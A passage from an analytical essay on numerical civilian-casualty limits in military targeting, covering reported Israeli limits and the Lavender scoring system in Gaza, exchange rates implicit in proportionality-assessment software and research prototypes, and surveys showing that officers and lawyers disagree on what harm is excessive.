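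If that happened often, estimates would pile up just below the limit, with unusually few just above it, which anyone with access to the strike files could check. A pile-up alone would not show whether planners had made the strikes safer or only lowered the estimates, but comparing the estimates with the actual outcomes would. The claim that cut-off values lead planners to take fewer precautions is a reasonable inference from how people respond to targets and limits, but nobody has measured the effect in a military.

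### The limits reported from Gaza

The most detailed and most disputed public account of numerical limits in a current war concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham with the magazine's sister publication Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

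In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and it authorised no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a possible target at home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. It authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander on several occasions.

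| What the officers reported | Figure | Basis in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior operative | Up to 15 or 20 | Two anonymous officers |
| Civilian deaths authorised for one senior commander | More than 100, several times | Anonymous officers, number not given |
| People the Lavender system marked | Up to 37,000 | Four anonymous officers; the military denies that such a kill list existed |
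| Accuracy in a manual check | 90 per cent | Anonymous officers |
| Time spent checking one target | About 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, "B." |

The limit for junior operatives seems to have worked like a cut-off value. Dorsey quotes one of the magazine's interviewees, who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed in a strike that killed 20 civilians "even without special permission", and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". This is the most direct testimony for her charge that a limit on authority can become the standard for what is acceptable. But it is one person's account, and Corn could fairly answer that it describes officers who stopped applying the law, although a referral rule does not require that.

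The Israeli and American figures are hard to compare directly. The US value for a minor commander was typically zero, but it covered the injured as well as the dead, and an officer could exceed it with a phone call. The reported Israeli figures covered only deaths, and the officer did not need to call. Five months before the magazine's report, and without relying on its sources, Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, took a strike on Jabalia as a sign that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the United States against Islamic State. One strike is weak evidence of a policy, but it is consistent with the officers' accounts.

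### What Lavender added

According to +972 Magazine, software called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 gives examples of these characteristics, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

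Lavender's scores determined whom the limits of 15 or 20 applied to, though nobody in the article says that Lavender chose the limits themselves. Once a score classed a man as a junior operative, the limit for that category applied to him, and the army could bomb his home at night with his family and neighbours inside. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when he had entered the house.

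Whether someone counted as an operative or a civilian depended on the score that the army required, and the army changed that score. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the targets then included police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold therefore extended the allowance of 15 or 20 deaths to strikes on people whose death offered little or no military advantage, even though no one had changed the allowance.

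About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt its output without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate held across 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were misidentified. The true share of unlawful targets could be higher, because the article describes the check as one of affiliation with Hamas, which ran a government as well as a military wing. These errors also make the casualty figure misleading, because a civilian wrongly selected as a target is not counted among the expected civilian deaths, and killing him brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths that are counted.

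By his account, B. spent the 20 seconds making sure that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval. Permission to bomb also required an examination of collateral damage, which he did not include in the 20 seconds. The magazine reports that automated software often gave this later step wrong counts of the people in each house. If so, the strike was approved after a very short check of the target and a collateral damage check that relied on a poor estimate.

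Two of the officers partly defended the practice. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another argued that an army at war has no time to build a full case against every junior militant, so it accepts a margin of error. Both arguments have merit, since a system that scores everyone by the same method may prevent some acts of revenge, and an army facing tens of thousands of fighters cannot investigate each of them for weeks. But B. also described constant pressure from his superiors for more targets, and a consistent method gives little protection if commanders lower the required score whenever they want a longer list.

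The number of targets also matters more than the debate over 15 or 20 suggests, because a limit per strike doesn't limit the total. A force that allows 30 casualties for each of ten leaders has authorised at most 300. If an army attacked all 37,000 people on a list and each strike killed 15 civilians, more than half a million would die, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody reports a plan to do that, and the Palestinian Health Ministry counted some 15,000 deaths from all kinds of attack in the first six weeks. The calculation only shows that a limit commanders could defend for a few targets may permit enormous harm when software supplies thousands.

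### The denials and the later reporting

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the central claims. It told +972 Magazine that its software consists of "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. It wrote to the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and operatives, and follows the rules of proportionality and precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF objects to calling Lavender a "system". The IDF calls it a database, not a list of confirmed targets.

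Both sides say that software helped analysts find targets, and in an earlier statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the military acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". They disagree about whether analysts really checked the results. The statement about procedure does not by itself refute B.'s account of practice, because officers could have had a written duty to check and still checked only for a man's voice.

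The military's denial that it uses an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024) is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom +972 Magazine calls "Col. Yoav". In footage the magazine obtained, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the military had used it in Gaza in May 2021. He also stressed that people take the final decisions. The lecture is evidence that such a tool exists, but not evidence for the limits of 15 or 20, for which the officers remain the main source. Fortune (2024) and other outlets repeated those figures from the same article, so their coverage does not confirm them.

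Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding makes the reports of wrong household counts more credible, though it does not show what limits the army set.

In December 2024 Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported in The New York Times that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters after 7 October and that many more civilians had died as a result. Corn and Charles Wald, the general who had been unable to fire at Mullah Omar in 2001, wrote a reply. According to a summary by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, where Corn is an adviser, they argued that the newspaper had misunderstood what compliance with the law requires, especially about proportionality.

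Their objection is sound about the limit itself. An army that raises its cut-off value from zero to 20 lets lower-ranking officers decide, and the law of war does not forbid that. Each of those officers must then weigh the expected deaths against what killing one particular man would achieve. The intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham said this step largely disappeared.

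## The exchange rate a recommendation requires

A cut-off value concerns only harm, so a force can apply it without asking what a strike would achieve. To recommend a strike, software has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which requires an exchange rate. This rate is the amount of military advantage that the software treats as outweighing one unit of civilian harm. The designers may have entered it as a number, or it may result from rules and training examples that nobody chose with a rate in mind.

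The recommendation on the colonel's screen already implies an exchange rate between military success and casualties. Waiting until tomorrow morning would cut the casualty estimate from 4 to 1 and the chance of success from 90 to 60 per cent. If the system weighs expected gain against expected harm, it can recommend striking this evening only when 30 percentage points of success are worth at least three casualties, which makes destroying the launchers worth at least ten casualties. If the colonel thinks destroying them is worth six, both strikes would still bring more gain than harm, but the morning strike would be better.

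### A linear rule

In the simplest rule of this kind, the system recommends a strike when

A − k × D ≥ 0

where A is a score for military advantage, D is the expected number of civilian deaths, and k is the exchange rate, in points of advantage per death. Take two invented strikes. The first has an advantage score of 60 and 10 expected deaths, the second a score of 30 and 4 expected deaths.

| Exchange rate (k) | First strike | Second strike |
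|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 − 50 = 10, recommended | 30 − 20 = 10, recommended |
| 7 | 60 − 70 = −10, not recommended | 30 − 28 = 2, recommended |
| 8 | 60 − 80 = −20, not recommended | 30 − 32 = −2, not recommended |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The first strike offers 6 points of advantage per expected death and the second offers 7.5, so each passes unless k exceeds its ratio. Better surveillance would not settle a dispute between an officer who wants k set at 5 and one who wants 8, but it could change the result when a strike's ratio is close to k. If k is 7, for example, the second strike fails when the forecast rises from 4 deaths to 4.3.

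The rate also decides which strike ranks first. At 5 the two strikes tie. At 4 the first leads by 20 points to 14, and at 6 the second leads by 6 points to 0. An approver who sees only the top-ranked strike would see a different one after a small change in the rate, although both strikes pass at all three rates.

Military advantage, unlike deaths, has no natural unit, so a score of 60 means 60 points on whatever scale the staff invented. If they double every score and leave k at 8, the two strikes score 120 and 60, and both now pass, with 40 and 28 points to spare. The original scores would also pass both strikes at a rate of 4, with margins half as large. Doubling the scores therefore halves the effective rate.

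An inspector who checked only the value of k would therefore miss the change. Gradually inflating the scores would have the same effect, and officers who want their targets approved have a reason to score them generously. The zero point also matters, since adding 10 points to every target's score would allow the first strike at a rate of 7. A force could keep the scale stable by giving fixed scores to some reference targets, but someone would still have to decide their relative value, such as how many rocket launchers are worth one bridge.

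### The rate hidden in a confidence threshold

Some systems estimate how likely it is that a person or building is a lawful target and recommend a strike above a set level of confidence, without ever scoring advantage. That threshold also implies an exchange rate between two kinds of error, striking a person or building that is not a lawful target and failing to strike one that is.

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, W the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of a missed one. Striking risks a wrongful strike with probability 1 − p, while holding back risks a missed one with probability p. Striking has the lower expected cost when

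(1 − p) × W < p × M, or W / M < p / (1 − p)

At a threshold of 90 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A force that acts only above 90 per cent treats a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed one.

| Threshold | Weight of a wrongful strike relative to a missed one |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| 80 per cent | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
| 95 per cent | 19 |
| 99 per cent | 99 |

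Software that labels each person as a civilian or a fighter, whichever is likelier, uses the threshold in the first row. A programmer may pick 50 or 90 per cent only because it is a round number, so using the first row doesn't mean that anyone believed the two errors are equally bad. But anyone defending a threshold would have to accept the ratio that goes with it.

The derivation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that nine in ten people rated at 90 per cent are lawful targets. Lavender's score from 1 to 100 may not be such a probability. The 90 per cent accuracy that the Israeli officers reported was an average over a sample, and men just above the required score were probably misidentified more often than average. But if people with higher scores are more likely to be militants, lowering the required score on days without enough targets lowers the weight given to a wrongful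 strike. If the probability at the required score fell from 90 to 80 per cent, that weight would fall from 9 to 4.

A single threshold also applies the same ratio between the harm of a missed target and the harm of a mistaken attack to every case, even though both harms vary. Missing a man who is about to fire a rocket is worse than missing a clerk, and wrongly bombing a man at home with his family is worse than wrongly shooting him alone on a road.

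### Programs that give a verdict on proportionality

Several researchers have tried to compute the whole judgement. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands, working alone and with others, has published a series of such models, all of them research prototypes.

*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) describes a program that combines a neural network with fuzzy logic. In fuzzy logic, a value can belong partly to several categories, so a level of harm can be mostly "medium" and slightly "high". The program's four inputs are civilian injury, civilian death, damage to civilian objects, and military advantage. Its rules are written in ordinary words, and one of them classifies an attack as highly disproportional if injury is low, deaths are high, civilian objects suffer damage, and the advantage is very low. The neural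 network uses examples to learn where each category should begin and end.

This program has an exchange rate wherever its verdict changes, even though it has no k. If an attack with many deaths becomes proportional when the advantage rises from medium to high, then under its rules the extra advantage is enough to outweigh those deaths.

Maathuis and Scharringa built four versions of the program. When it classified attacks as either proportional or disproportional, it was right in 72 per cent of cases without counting psychological harm and 64 per cent when counting it. When it used four grades, it was right in 61 per cent without psychological harm and 68 per cent with it. They do not report how many examples they used, who decided the correct answers, or how often the program approved an attack it should have refused. That last figure matters more than overall accuracy if wrongly approving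 an attack is worse than wrongly refusing one.

The source of the verdicts is clearer in later work. Maathuis (2026), in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, took them from a table of expert rules. Injury, death and advantage can each be low, medium or high, and object damage is either present or absent, which makes 54 combinations. The table rates 34 of them proportional. When injury includes psychological harm, the number falls to 30, so the decision to count that harm changes at least four verdicts before anyone assesses a real attack.

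The table also provides a baseline for accuracy. A program that always answered "proportional" would be right on 34 of the 54 rows (63 per cent), or on 30 (56 per cent) when psychological harm counts. Maathuis and Scharringa do not say how the examples for the neuro-fuzzy program were balanced, but if the balance was similar, the program's scores of 72 and 64 per cent would each be only eight or nine points above this baseline.

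Maathuis (2026), in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trained a program by giving it 10 points for each verdict that matched the expert rule and deducting 10 for each that did not. The program reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the same rules supplied both the training and the test, so this result shows that it memorised 54 answers and is no evidence that those answers are right. With psychological harm included, 32 combinations count as proportional in this paper, compared with 30 in the system dynamics paper, and neither paper explains the difference.

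Equal rewards and penalties make the two errors equally bad. That has no effect while the table gives one definite answer per row, but if experts disagreed about a row, the program would learn to approve whenever more than half of them did. To raise that threshold to 90 per cent, Maathuis would have to increase the penalty for a wrongful approval from 10 points to 170, with the other values unchanged.

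Training by reward can also fail without any obvious sign. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (2026), Maathuis tried two more learning methods on the same 54 combinations. One reached 100 per cent accuracy. The other settled at a high reward, but only about 44 per cent of its verdicts were right, and it misjudged more than half of the disproportional cases.

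One model writes the exchange rate down. Maathuis (2025), in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, and does the same for each military objective. An attack is proportional if

advantage ≥ α × collateral damage

and disproportional if

collateral damage > β × advantage

Here α plays the same role as k. Maathuis gives no values for α and β and no method for choosing them. The two conditions can leave a gap between them. With α at 6 and β at 0.25, an attack is proportional if it offers at least 6 points of advantage per unit of damage and disproportional if it offers fewer than 4, and the formulas don't classify anything in between. That gap could have identified the cases that need a person's judgment, but the simulation classified all 1,000 of its scenarios. It rated 630 of them proportional,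 the same 63 per cent as in the expert table. One would expect this match if the scenarios came evenly from similar rules, so the figure probably reflects the rules and is little guide to how often real attacks are proportional.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system planning an attack together and learning from each other. The attack would disable an enemy's air-defence network for an hour, in a coastal city where hospitals depend on the same infrastructure. The researchers chose the starting values themselves, including 0.40 for the officer's trust in the AI and 0.20 for the authority the officer delegates to it. Over a one-hour planning period, the proportionality score was positive 44 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a reason to delay, abort or replan the attack.

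The score fell because military advantage in this simulation depends partly on how much authority the AI has, which is an unusual design choice. When uncertainty made the officer's trust collapse, the officer took authority back, and the advantage dropped below zero. Delegation might affect an attack's chance of success, but the value of an hour without enemy air defences does not depend on how much an officer trusts a computer. Maathuis and Cools cite as evidence for the model that it "reproduces expected doctrinal behaviour", for example by reducing the AI's authority under uncertainty. This behaviour confirms that the simulation does what its designers intended.

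The oldest of these models involved the most contact with soldiers. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020) drew on interviews with 40 commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. One commander said that estimates of military advantage rest on "the feeling of knowing the opponent", which suggests that an advantage score may have little evidence behind it. The team tested the program on two invented cyber operations with four experts, who also supplied the input values. The program rated the first attack disproportional; three experts agreed and one disagreed. All four agreed with its assessment of the second.

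Two cases are too few to measure accuracy, and adding more would not solve the underlying problem. Unlike a casualty estimate, a verdict of "excessive" can only be checked against another person's verdict, so an accuracy figure measures agreement with whoever supplied the answers. Maathuis leaves calibration against real attacks to future research, but that would show what commanders did, which may differ from what the law required.

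### Whether a program can judge what is excessive

Many lawyers think that the whole enterprise is mistaken. Dorsey, who made the case against cut-off values, extends it to AI, and her argument has roughly these steps:

1. The proportionality rule requires a reasonable commander to judge each attack in good faith and in its own circumstances.
2. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure, and the law sets no rate between them.
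3. Some of the harm that counts, such as mental injury or the loss of a livelihood, does not reduce to data, so calculations tend to leave it out.
4. A program can compare harm with advantage only through parameters that someone fixed before the attack.
5. The program's output is therefore not the judgement that the rule requires.

The first two premises describe the law fairly. The third is a claim about habits, and Dorsey supports it with a case from Vietnam, where the US military scored the pacification of villages on measures such as enemy presence. Because the inputs were subjective and manipulated, the scores failed to capture conditions on the ground. The estimates on the colonel's screen have a similar fault, since neither includes the loss of the water supply. But programs can include more than they usually do. Maathuis added psychological harm to hers, though only as an influence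 on whether injury is rated low, medium or high, and an analyst would still need some basis for choosing the rating.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A program can respond only to circumstances that its designers made into inputs. A commander may learn at the last minute that the enemy is already withdrawing, and see at once that a strike has lost most of its value. If the program has no input for the withdrawal, its advantage score will not change.

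Defenders of explicit rates reply that commanders already trade lives against military gains whenever they approve or refuse a strike. Suppose a commander approves the first of the two invented strikes, with 60 points of advantage and 10 expected deaths. That implies a rate of at most 6 points per death. If the commander then refuses the second strike, with 30 points and 4 expected deaths, that implies a rate above 7.5. No single rate fits both decisions. The commander may have a good reason that the scores omit, or may have been inconsistent, and without numbers nobody would think to ask which. If the rate is explicit, a lawyer or a minister can also object to it before the first strike.

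This reply refutes the idea that harm and advantage cannot be compared at all, because a decision compares them. It is less effective against the fourth premise, because a rate worked out from past decisions describes those decisions, and using it to settle the next one assumes that nothing important has changed. How easily people can inspect the rate also depends on the system's design. Anyone can read a table of 54 rows and dispute row 17. In a trained network, the rate is spread over many weights, and an inspector has to infer it by changing the inputs and seeing when the verdict changes. In either case, the inspector must also see how the staff score advantage to interpret the rate.

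Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, are also critics, but they make it harder to see the dispute as one between law and machines. They argue that proportionality thinking and AI both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to quantify the world. In their account, proportionality has grown from a limited space for discretion into a "master norm" that helps new technologies pass as lawful. If they are right, lawyers cannot simply appeal to proportionality as a defence against calculation, because people now apply the rule in a way that encourages calculation.

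The people who build these models are often cautious about them. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, proposes a weighting model but questions whether such a model could explain its results and how it would fit the standard of the reasonable commander. Woodcock later concluded that AI is unfit for proportionality assessments because they require weighing human lives against perceived military gain, according to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023).

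Formulas can also serve the more modest purpose of showing how variables depend on one another. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) use equations this way to set out their approach to doubt in targeting, and warn against reading them as an attempt to make targeting mechanical. Dorsey's five steps do not rule out this use, since the commander still makes the judgement. They are a strong objection to a program that decides by a preset rate, but a much weaker one to a program that calculates the rate a proposed strike implies and leaves the commander to accept or reject it.

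### Rules that bend, and rules that leave cases open

The linear rule has features that many people would reject even if they accepted some exchange rate. It allows any number of deaths if the advantage score is high enough. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of killing 40 people as equal to killing 4 for certain, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

A designer can change this by letting the rate rise with the number of deaths. Suppose each of the first five deaths subtracts 5 points and each further death subtracts 10. The first invented strike then loses 25 + 50 = 75 points, more than its 60 points of advantage, and fails. The second loses 20 and passes. But planners could get round the rule by dividing an attack, because ten strikes with one expected death each would lose only 50 points in total. The rule would therefore need a definition of a single attack, which is already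 disputed in law.

More complicated rules are not always closer to the legal question. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, Maathuis (2026) objects that existing tools often rely on a fixed threshold or a linear trade-off, and proposes a grid in which each cell holds the verdict on one local attack. At every step, each cell adopts the majority verdict of its eight neighbours. This might represent how habits spread through an army, but it would be legally wrong as a way to assess an attack, because the verdict would come to depend on what others had decided nearby. The results are also unclear, because proportional verdicts almost disappear according to the text but rise to about 90 per cent in the table.

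Another approach avoids the exchange rate. One option is plainly better than another if it offers more advantage for no more harm, or less harm for at least as much advantage. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A third strike with 55 points and 12 expected deaths would be worse than the first invented strike in both respects, so a program could discard it without putting a value on a life. The program could not choose between the first strike and the second, or between the colonel's evening and morning. It also could not determine whether the best available option is still excessive.

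A system can also work with a range of rates, which falls between a full ranking and a partial one. Suppose the people responsible cannot agree on the rate k but all accept that it lies between 5 and 8. A strike with 90 points and 10 expected deaths passes at every rate in the range, and one with 20 points and 5 expected deaths fails at every rate. Both of the original strikes pass at 5 and fail at 8, so the system would leave them to the commander. The war crimes committee similarly distinguished the ammunition dump, the refugee camp and the hard cases in the middle.

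Someone still has to choose the ends of the range, and a wide range settles few cases. The commander also needs a way to decide the cases it leaves open. Boogaard (2019), in *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity*, would lean towards protecting civilians in those cases, as the Red Cross commentary does where there is reason to hesitate. None of Maathuis's models has a category for doubtful cases. Even the neuro-fuzzy program with four grades uses three for disproportional attacks and one for proportional ones.

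A system that flags clear cases can cause the same problem as cut-off values if officers start to treat a "clearly acceptable" label as permission. A designer could avoid that label by having the system flag only strikes that look clearly excessive. Busy officers might still take the absence of a flag as approval, and the threshold for a flag would still imply how bad a needless warning is compared with a missed one. Flagging a strike only when the system is at least 90 per cent sure that the harm is excessive treats a needless warning as nine times as bad as a missed one, which is hard to defend when a needless warning takes a few minutes of a commander's time.

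## How far trained people agree on what is excessive

An accuracy score for a proportionality program means little unless the people who supplied the answers it is scored against would mostly agree with one another. If nine in ten trained officers judged the same attacks excessive, a program that matched them would at least reflect a professional standard. The war crimes committee of 2000 doubted that commanders would always agree in close cases, but it had no data. Aaron O'Connell, a retired Marine colonel, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that the imagined reasonable person has to decide whether 20, 200 or 2,000 civilian deaths are too many, and called this "a pretty loose standard". Researchers have since tested how loose it is by showing invented military plans to officers, lawyers, philosophers and ordinary citizens.

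### Agreement on the rule but not on the number

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test, a survey of 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much incidental civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

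The researchers judged the answers by three criteria: experts should converge on similar answers, respond to the facts that matter under the rule, and resist biases. The academics and officers did well on the second criterion, unlike the citizens. Both trained groups also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither converged to a reasonable degree on what it allows in a particular case.

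Two of the researchers later cited the study in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) as an example of how anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand, can harm legal and moral choices. The participants' expertise apparently did not protect them from this bias.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the lack of agreement as a missing coefficient, much like the exchange rate k. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, he said that someone would have to multiply the military value by this coefficient to get the permitted number of casualties, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The team had hoped the experts would supply the number.

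The Israel Democracy Institute reports that the level of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Statman, who helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code, said they tolerated fewer than their "international counterparts", but the only foreign officers in the study were American. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what an army does, as the later reports from Gaza suggest.

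Untrained people seem to share some of the law's concerns, despite the citizens' poor result. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, an experiment with 3,000 US citizens, people preferred attacks on military targets to attacks on civilian ones and tried to limit harm to foreign civilians. Judging which of two attacks is worse is probably easier than saying how many deaths would make either one wrong.

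### Whether a short scenario is a fair test

Some military lawyers distrust this kind of survey. In Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*, Laurie Blank, Eric Jensen and Geoffrey Corn, who also defended cut-off values, criticised two earlier surveys. They objected that the scenarios lacked context and did not mention the word "excessive". They also objected that one survey sought the views of people without military experience and asked people to judge an attack by its results, when the legal test is what the commander expected.

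The last objection is weak against the 2020 study, which included 234 officers. The complaint about context is more serious. A real commander knows what the enemy is doing and which other weapons are available. If the scenario leaves this out, officers may assume different facts, and some of their apparent disagreement about values will come from those assumptions.

Janina Dill, who designed one of the criticised surveys, answered the criticism in *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, published in Just Security. She accepted that real decisions involve more context, but argued that someone still has to weigh lives against military gain after considering all of it. In her view, a survey with more tactical detail would partly measure how people interpret that detail. She also argued that this weighing draws on people's most basic moral commitments,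 so it is not a technical military question.

Dill is right about what is left to judge, but her reply does not show how much of the measured disagreement would remain in a well-briefed headquarters. Researchers could test this by giving one group of officers a short scenario and another group a full target file, with the same military advantage and casualty estimate in both. If the answers varied as widely in both groups, missing context would be a poor explanation for the disagreement.

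### Facts and politics in lawyers' verdicts

An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), examines in more detail what affects a trained person's verdict. Its participants were 331 Israeli legal experts recruited in the summer of 2013. Half were studying for a master's degree in law, and the rest were lawyers in the public or private sector. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportional.

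The versions combined four goals with four levels of danger to people's rights. The weakest goal was punishment. The plan that endangered rights most was an attack on a car in an urban area, with no mention of whether soldiers could capture the men instead. Each later version strengthened the goal or reduced the danger by one step.

| Step | Change in the chance of a "proportional" verdict, in percentage points | Statistically clear? |
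|---|---|---|
| Goal: preventing an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 | Yes |
| Goal: the attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 | No |
| Goal: the targets are senior | +7.6 | No |
| Danger: capture is not feasible | +13.6 | Borderline |
| Danger: the car is outside the urban area | +23.7 | Yes |
| Danger: the men are on a motorcycle, so no other passengers are likely | +1.9 | No |

The lawyers responded to the facts roughly as the law requires. They were more willing to approve a plan that prevented an attack or spared bystanders. The severity of the prevented attack made no detectable difference, although it should count heavily in assessing military advantage. The wording may have been too weak or the sample too small to show an effect.

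Political views made a bigger difference than any single fact about the attack. With other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance of a "proportional" verdict was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 per cent for people in the centre and 52.1 per cent for doves. The gap between hawks and doves, almost 39 points, was larger than the effect of moving the attack out of the city. Researchers can't assign political views at random, so something else that goes with them could explain part of the gap.

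Hawks and doves became more favourable by a similar amount when the plan became less dangerous, though a sample of 331 could miss a modest difference. They seemed to differ mainly in how favourable they were to begin with. Under the linear rule, a hawk and a dove could give every fact the same weight and still disagree, because the dove requires a larger surplus of advantage over harm before approving.

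The researchers compared the balancing question alone with a longer test that also asked whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would work and whether a less harmful plan was available. Fewer plans passed the longer test, but political views affected people's judgments at least as much as in the shorter one.

The experiment concerned one country and one controversial practice, and the plans were hypothetical. The researchers suspected that in real decisions the facts would matter more and ideology less. No version included a number of expected deaths, so the results cannot provide an exchange rate either.

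### The political divide outside the courtroom

Later work found a similar divide among ordinary people and did ask them for numbers. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States. According to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026), most participants read about a country that had been attacked and was preparing to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

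People on the right consistently gave higher numbers than people on the left. The pattern held whether the enemy was a real rival, a strategic partner or an invented country, and when participants imagined themselves as neutral observers. The researchers also asked participants how many deaths they thought the attack could not avoid, to separate moral limits from beliefs about what was practical. Statistically, the left's greater concern for protecting individuals from harm and treating them fairly best explained the divide. Stronger group loyalty among people on the right did not explain it.

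In the last study, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their own political side either largely accepted civilian casualties or strongly opposed them. The data changed what participants believed about their side, but not their own limits on casualties. If officers react the same way, telling them their colleagues' average answer would not move their own answers closer to it, although nobody in these studies was answering as an officer under orders.

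For *When ideology matters*, Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 119 Jewish Israelis just after a war. Among those whose views on the conflict carried no moral conviction, left and right differed little or not at all in how readily they accepted collateral damage. The sample was small, and people who command strikes or write the rules for them may well hold their views with moral conviction.

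### Turning ten answers into one limit

Suppose a force wants its software to learn a casualty limit from its officers. It asks ten of them for the highest casualty estimate they would accept in the strike on the rocket launchers. In this invented example, they answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 12, 20, 50 and 200. The force can combine these answers into a single limit in several ways.

| Way of combining the answers | Learned limit | Officers who would accept a strike at that limit |
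|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Median | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Highest limit that at least eight officers accept | 2 | 8 of 10 |

The colonel's evening strike, with an estimate of 4, is within the mean and median limits but exceeds the cautious limit. The morning strike, with an estimate of 1, is within all three. No officer proposed the mean of 30 or the median of 6, but a screen could display either as the view of the army's officers.

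The mean depends heavily on one person. Without the officer who answered 200, it falls from 30 to about 11. If that officer had said 1,000, the mean would be 110 and the other two limits would stay the same. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it depends on who is on the panel. If the force adds three officers who each say 20, the median doubles from 6 to 12.

A programmer may make this choice without noticing it. Software that learns a single number by minimising the squared distance from the officers' answers will learn the mean. If it minimises the absolute distance, it will learn the median. If the programmer penalises a limit four times as heavily for being too high as for being too low, the result is the 20th percentile, which here lies between 1 and 2. All three are standard ways to train a model, and each favours different officers' answers.

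In other fields, analysts can give more weight to experts who are persistently more accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 expert panels and rejected the hypothesis that differences in the experts' performance were due to chance. An army could weight casualty estimates this way if it investigated enough strikes afterwards, but it could not do the same for judgments about the limit on acceptable casualties, because no outcome can confirm them.

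Disagreement also limits how accurate any program can be. Six of the ten officers would accept the evening strike and four would refuse it, so a program's recommendation can match the judgement of at most 60 per cent of them.

It is also unclear who should be on the panel. Officers have experience of combat, but Dill points out that civilian leaders make some of these decisions in some militaries, and that armies fight in the name of citizens, who have a stake in how they fight. Panels of officers and academics also leave out the civilians at risk from attacks. *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, a study of Afghan civilians' attitudes to wartime harm, is a rare attempt to find out what such people think.

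### A common standard or one side of a dispute

The disagreement among officers can be a reason to adopt a common standard. If their limits really range from 0 to 200, a family's safety depends on who is on duty that night. Few people would defend that as sensible discretion, especially if the officer's politics explain part of the difference. Software that applies one limit would at least treat similar families alike.

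But the same evidence shows that there is no agreed standard to put into the software. Setting the limit at 6 overrules both the officers who said 2 and those who said 20 in every strike. When officers decide separately, some decisions may be harsh and others cautious, whereas a common limit that is set too high applies the same error to every strike. Approvers who see that limit daily may also forget that half the panel would have rejected it.

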